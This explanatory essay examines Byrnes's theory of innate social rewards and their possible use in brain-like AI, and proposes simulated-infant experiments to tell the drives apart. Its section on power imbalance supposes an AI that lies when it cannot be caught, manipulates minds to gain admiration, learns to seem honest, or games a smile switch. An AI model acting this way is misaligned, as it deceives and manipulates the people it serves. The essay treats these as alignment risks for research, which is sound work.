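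Wanting approval may not explain all conformity either. Theriault, Young and Feldman Barrett (2021) distinguish seeking a reputation from what they call a "sense of should", a felt obligation to meet other people's expectations without aiming at any reward, social or otherwise. Byrnes can accept much of this, because in his theory imagined approval can shape what feels right even when people aren't aiming at approval. But somebody who felt the obligation and got no pleasure from approval, real or imagined, would fit the 2021 account and be hard for Byrnes's theory to explain.

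### How the candidates measure up

| Candidate | Trigger | Link to learned concepts | Size and time course | Predicted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attending to people | Detectors for faces, voices and movement | Predictors trained on those detectors | Probably grows with isolation; amounts unknown | Seeking people out, but also screens and dolls |
| Influencing people | The timing of one's own actions and the replies, plus the person flag | Learning who replies, and to what | Longest rewarding delay unknown | Taking turns; protest when a partner stops replying |
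| Copying people | Easy for sounds, hard for faces and bodies | A stored memory of what the other person did | Known in part for birdsong only | Copying that brings neither benefit nor approval |
| Pleasing people (Approval Reward) | The person flag and a reading of feelings | The two predictors described above | Scales with arousal; amounts unknown | Copying what others approve of; pride; flattery |

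The reward for attending to other agents has the simplest trigger, and its mistakes are evidence of how it works. Byrnes says that a mirror in the room doesn't stop him feeling alone, and that photographs hardly seem to set off his sense of a person's presence. He suggests that the detectors respond less to anything a person can predict in full detail. Video sets them off more strongly, and people will happily watch other people on television for hours. A correct specification of the human drive should reproduce these mistakes, although a designer may want to leave them out of an AI.

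According to Asterisk, Catherine Dulac's laboratory identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when mice are reunited. This suggests a reward that depends on how long the animal has been alone. Engineers usually write a reward that is the same for every moment of company, regardless of any isolation beforehand.

A child who watches people could learn to follow their gaze without a reward for shared attention. Asterisk describes a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that starts with an innate detector for one thing making another move. Whatever causes the movement is probably a hand, so the model learns to recognize hands. Since people tend to look at what their hands are doing, it can then learn which way a person is looking. The model needs only simple visual cues and an innate face detector.

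Influence is harder, because the engineered reward needs a model of the other agent's choices, which a newborn lacks. A cruder measure might do instead:

responsiveness = chance of a reply just after the baby acts − chance of a "reply" at other times

Suppose a mother smiles or speaks in 60 percent of the seconds just after her baby coos, and in 20 percent of other seconds. Her responsiveness is the difference, 0.4. A recording of her that smiles 30 percent of the time whatever the baby does scores 0. A rattle that sounds only when the baby shakes it scores 1, but if the reward also requires the person flag, the baby gets no reward for the rattle. To measure responsiveness, the baby needs only a record of its own actions, a way to notice changes in a face or voice, and a short memory.

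This detector would make mistakes too. If a doorbell makes the baby coo and the mother speak, the detector credits the baby with a reply it didn't cause. A toy with a face and a motion sensor would also score well. Someone still has to specify how soon a reply must come and what counts as one, and nobody has measured either for a human reward of this kind.

A reward for copying faces and bodies is the weakest candidate, because it has no simple trigger and two other drives could produce the copying. Approval Reward predicts the most behaviour, but it depends on the least certain mechanism. Nobody knows how strong any of the four rewards is, so a programmer would have to find the weights by trial and error, as designers of simulated agents do now.

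### Could experience do the same job?

On the rival view, few of these drives need to be innate. Approval could be a secondary reward, valued because it leads to other good things. Babies with the same learning algorithm and broadly similar experiences would then all learn to want it. Byrnes calls this convergent learning, and Jacob Cannell's view of curiosity and empowerment is a version of it.

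*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reinforcement and punishment since early in human history, and that this starts the spread of norms. The argument holds on both views, whether approval is rewarding from birth or becomes rewarding in the first year of life.

Byrnes argues that the desire to be liked appears early and reliably, varies in strength from person to person, and persists even when nothing depends on being liked. These observations are not decisive, because babies soon learn that a pleased face brings comfort, and differences between people could come from experience as well as genes. Byrnes also cites reports that sociopaths often seek pity, which most people avoid because it conflicts with being admired. He takes this as a sign of how people behave socially without the innate drive.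 His evidence for the pity-seeking is a therapist's impressions and two people he has known.

Byrnes's best argument is about how learning works. He thinks people keep wanting something only if reward regularly follows within a second or so, or if they are consciously using it as a means to something else. People enjoy a compliment from a stranger on a train without planning to get anything from the stranger. If the compliment itself brought no reward, the pleasure should have faded long ago.

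A supporter of convergent learning could answer that a smile can become a secondary reward even if the food it predicts comes minutes later. In ordinary life, approval leads to benefits often enough to maintain that value, and a brain that doesn't make an exception for strangers on trains will continue to enjoy their compliments. Byrnes would say that brains do learn such exceptions when rewards consistently fail to arrive. We can't tell which view is right from adults' everyday behaviour, because no adult has lived in a world where approval never led to anything.

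Both sides expect most social behaviour to be learned, but they disagree about how many social rewards the learning starts with. Byrnes doesn't think the genome could specify a drive for status itself, because the steering part couldn't detect anything so abstract. He derives status-seeking, norm-following and credit-seeking from one circuit, although he thinks other circuits handle play, love and loneliness.

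### When one side is far more powerful

Byrnes wants the specification for use in brain-like AI. As Asterisk notes, the theory is much less useful if large language models turn out to be enough, since developers train them differently.

For a brain-like AI, Byrnes would leave out the rewards that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering. He would use ordinary machine learning to detect faces and speech. Designers could also choose whose approval the AI cares about, whereas parents can't choose this for their teenagers.

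Each drive has different effects when the agent is much stronger than the people around it. An AI rewarded only for attending to people has a reason to keep some people, or good recordings of them, around, but no reason to treat them well. More power makes an influence reward easier to get. An AI that wants to copy people may copy their vices, and it learns little from copying once it is more capable than they are. Byrnes expects an AI with only Sympathy Reward to maximize pleasure, for instance by strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin.

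Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this, because most people would be appalled by such a plan. But it has its own problem, which Byrnes presents as a debate between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist says that approval keeps people honest because people of similar power can catch and shame one another. Byrnes admits that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines being found out and feeling ashamed. An AI that could lie with no chance of discovery would not be deterred this way. An AI that wants admiration could also get more of it by altering people's minds than by deserving it.

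The optimist replies that approval also produces pride, which doesn't depend on being watched. People care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and nobody can brainwash a cartoon character. Byrnes finds that he worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't care, but hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing when he is sure he's right. So he seems to be protecting his self-image as an honest person, not his popularity.

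The pessimist answers that pride depends on occasional contact with people who can push back, and that both isolation and unchecked power tend to make people behave badly. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who in Byrnes's view stayed sane and humble through 30 years of great power in Singapore. This is a single case and open to dispute, and Lee's power was never absolute.

Byrnes concludes that motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they form in the right way. He compares two routes to pride. A man called Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur because the people he admires love wine, or because he loves wine himself and comes to admire others who share the interest. Byrnes expects the first route to go wrong in an AI. Suppose the AI wants the approval of someone called Hugh. Hugh's past approval will always have followed something that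 pleased him, but not always honesty. The AI is therefore likely to learn to seem honest, which is also easier to learn than being honest.

Byrnes prefers the second route. An AI that hates being confused and enjoys understanding things might come to take pride in telling the truth, even to people who don't want to hear it. He says he expects this plan to fail, but he thinks the others he has considered are worse.

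The optimist's case relies on people whose self-image formed while others could still punish them, so it is weak evidence about an agent that has become more powerful than everyone else. Whoever imagines a judge also decides what it approves of, a problem that Byrnes's cartoon example leaves out. Nobody can bribe a cartoon character, but a clever agent could gradually come to imagine a more lenient one.

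Retraining doesn't clearly help. If the AI's sense of right and wrong keeps updating from human reactions, it may eventually find situations where those reactions no longer reflect what people meant. If the updates stop, its old lessons may lose their meaning as its understanding of the world changes. Byrnes finds both options unacceptable and has no solution.

Humans do have one drive that works across a huge difference in power, the maternal instinct. Asterisk mentions Geoffrey Hinton's hope that something like it could help, because a baby has a lot of control over a much stronger and more intelligent mother. This at least starts from the right kind of relationship. But a mother responds to signals such as crying, and an AI that could silence the crying without helping the baby would have the same incentive to cheat as one seeking approval.

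### How simulations could tell the drives apart

Researchers could raise simulated infants in a small world with food, toys, screens, a caregiver and other agents. All the infants would have hunger and curiosity. One group would also have rewards for attention, influence, copying and approval, while four other groups would each lack a different one of these. A sixth group would have no social rewards, to test for convergent learning.

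If copying comes from wanting approval, removing the approval reward should eliminate most copying, while removing the copying reward should make little difference. If copying doesn't come from wanting approval, the two results should be reversed. Researchers would have to retune the weights of the remaining rewards after each removal, because otherwise a reward might look essential only because removing it upset the balance of the others.

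A second experiment, which would be unethical to run on babies, would vary whether the caregiver responds to the infant. Some infants would grow up with a responsive caregiver. Others would grow up with a recording of a caregiver responding to a different infant, and would get the same number of smiles and the same amount of food regardless of what they did. Afterwards, all the infants would meet a responsive stranger. Those with an attention reward should approach the stranger whichever caregiver they had. Those with only an influence reward who grew up with a recording should have little interest in people until they happen to discover that the stranger responds to them.

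The next table shows what infants with hunger, curiosity and one social reward each should do when an ordinary upbringing is followed by a sudden change:

| Social reward | The partner becomes a lively recording | The partner frowns when copied | A switch makes the partner smile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Keeps watching | Keeps watching | Little interest in the switch |
| Influence | Tries harder, then gives up | May copy more, to get the frown | Uses the switch |
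| Copying | Keeps copying | Keeps copying | Little interest in the switch |
| Approval | Watches the smiles but stops performing for them | Stops copying | Uses the switch, perhaps constantly |

The infants have to keep learning during these tests, unlike McGraw and colleagues' fish, or researchers will see only old habits. It would also help to measure how much food each infant gives up for its partner, because an infant might spend time with its partner out of a strong drive or just because it has nothing better to do.

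Researchers could also use the switch to test the power problem. They could train approval-seeking agents among equals, then give one of them the switch that controls the others' faces. If that agent uses it even when its partners' other behaviour shows that they are miserable, the result would support the pessimist's view. Researchers could then check whether agents that learned pride by Byrnes's second route resist using the switch for longer.

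All of these experiments would be too easy if the program directly gave each infant a value such as "partner 80 percent pleased", because the infant would not have to solve the grounding problem. A harder test would give the infant a camera, signals from its own simulated body and Byrnes's two predictors, then check whether the second predictor learns to track a partner's hidden feelings. In a comparison group, that predictor would never stop learning, and Byrnes's theory implies that it should gradually lose this ability. If both groups do equally well, or neither learns to read feelings, that would be evidence against this part of the theory.

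A simulation can show that a drive would be enough to produce some behaviour, but not that the brain uses that drive. To find out whether it does, Byrnes suggests finding one of the innate detectors, such as the one for faces, and tracing which groups of cells it sends signals to. One of those groups should act as the person flag, responding to voices and touch as well as faces.
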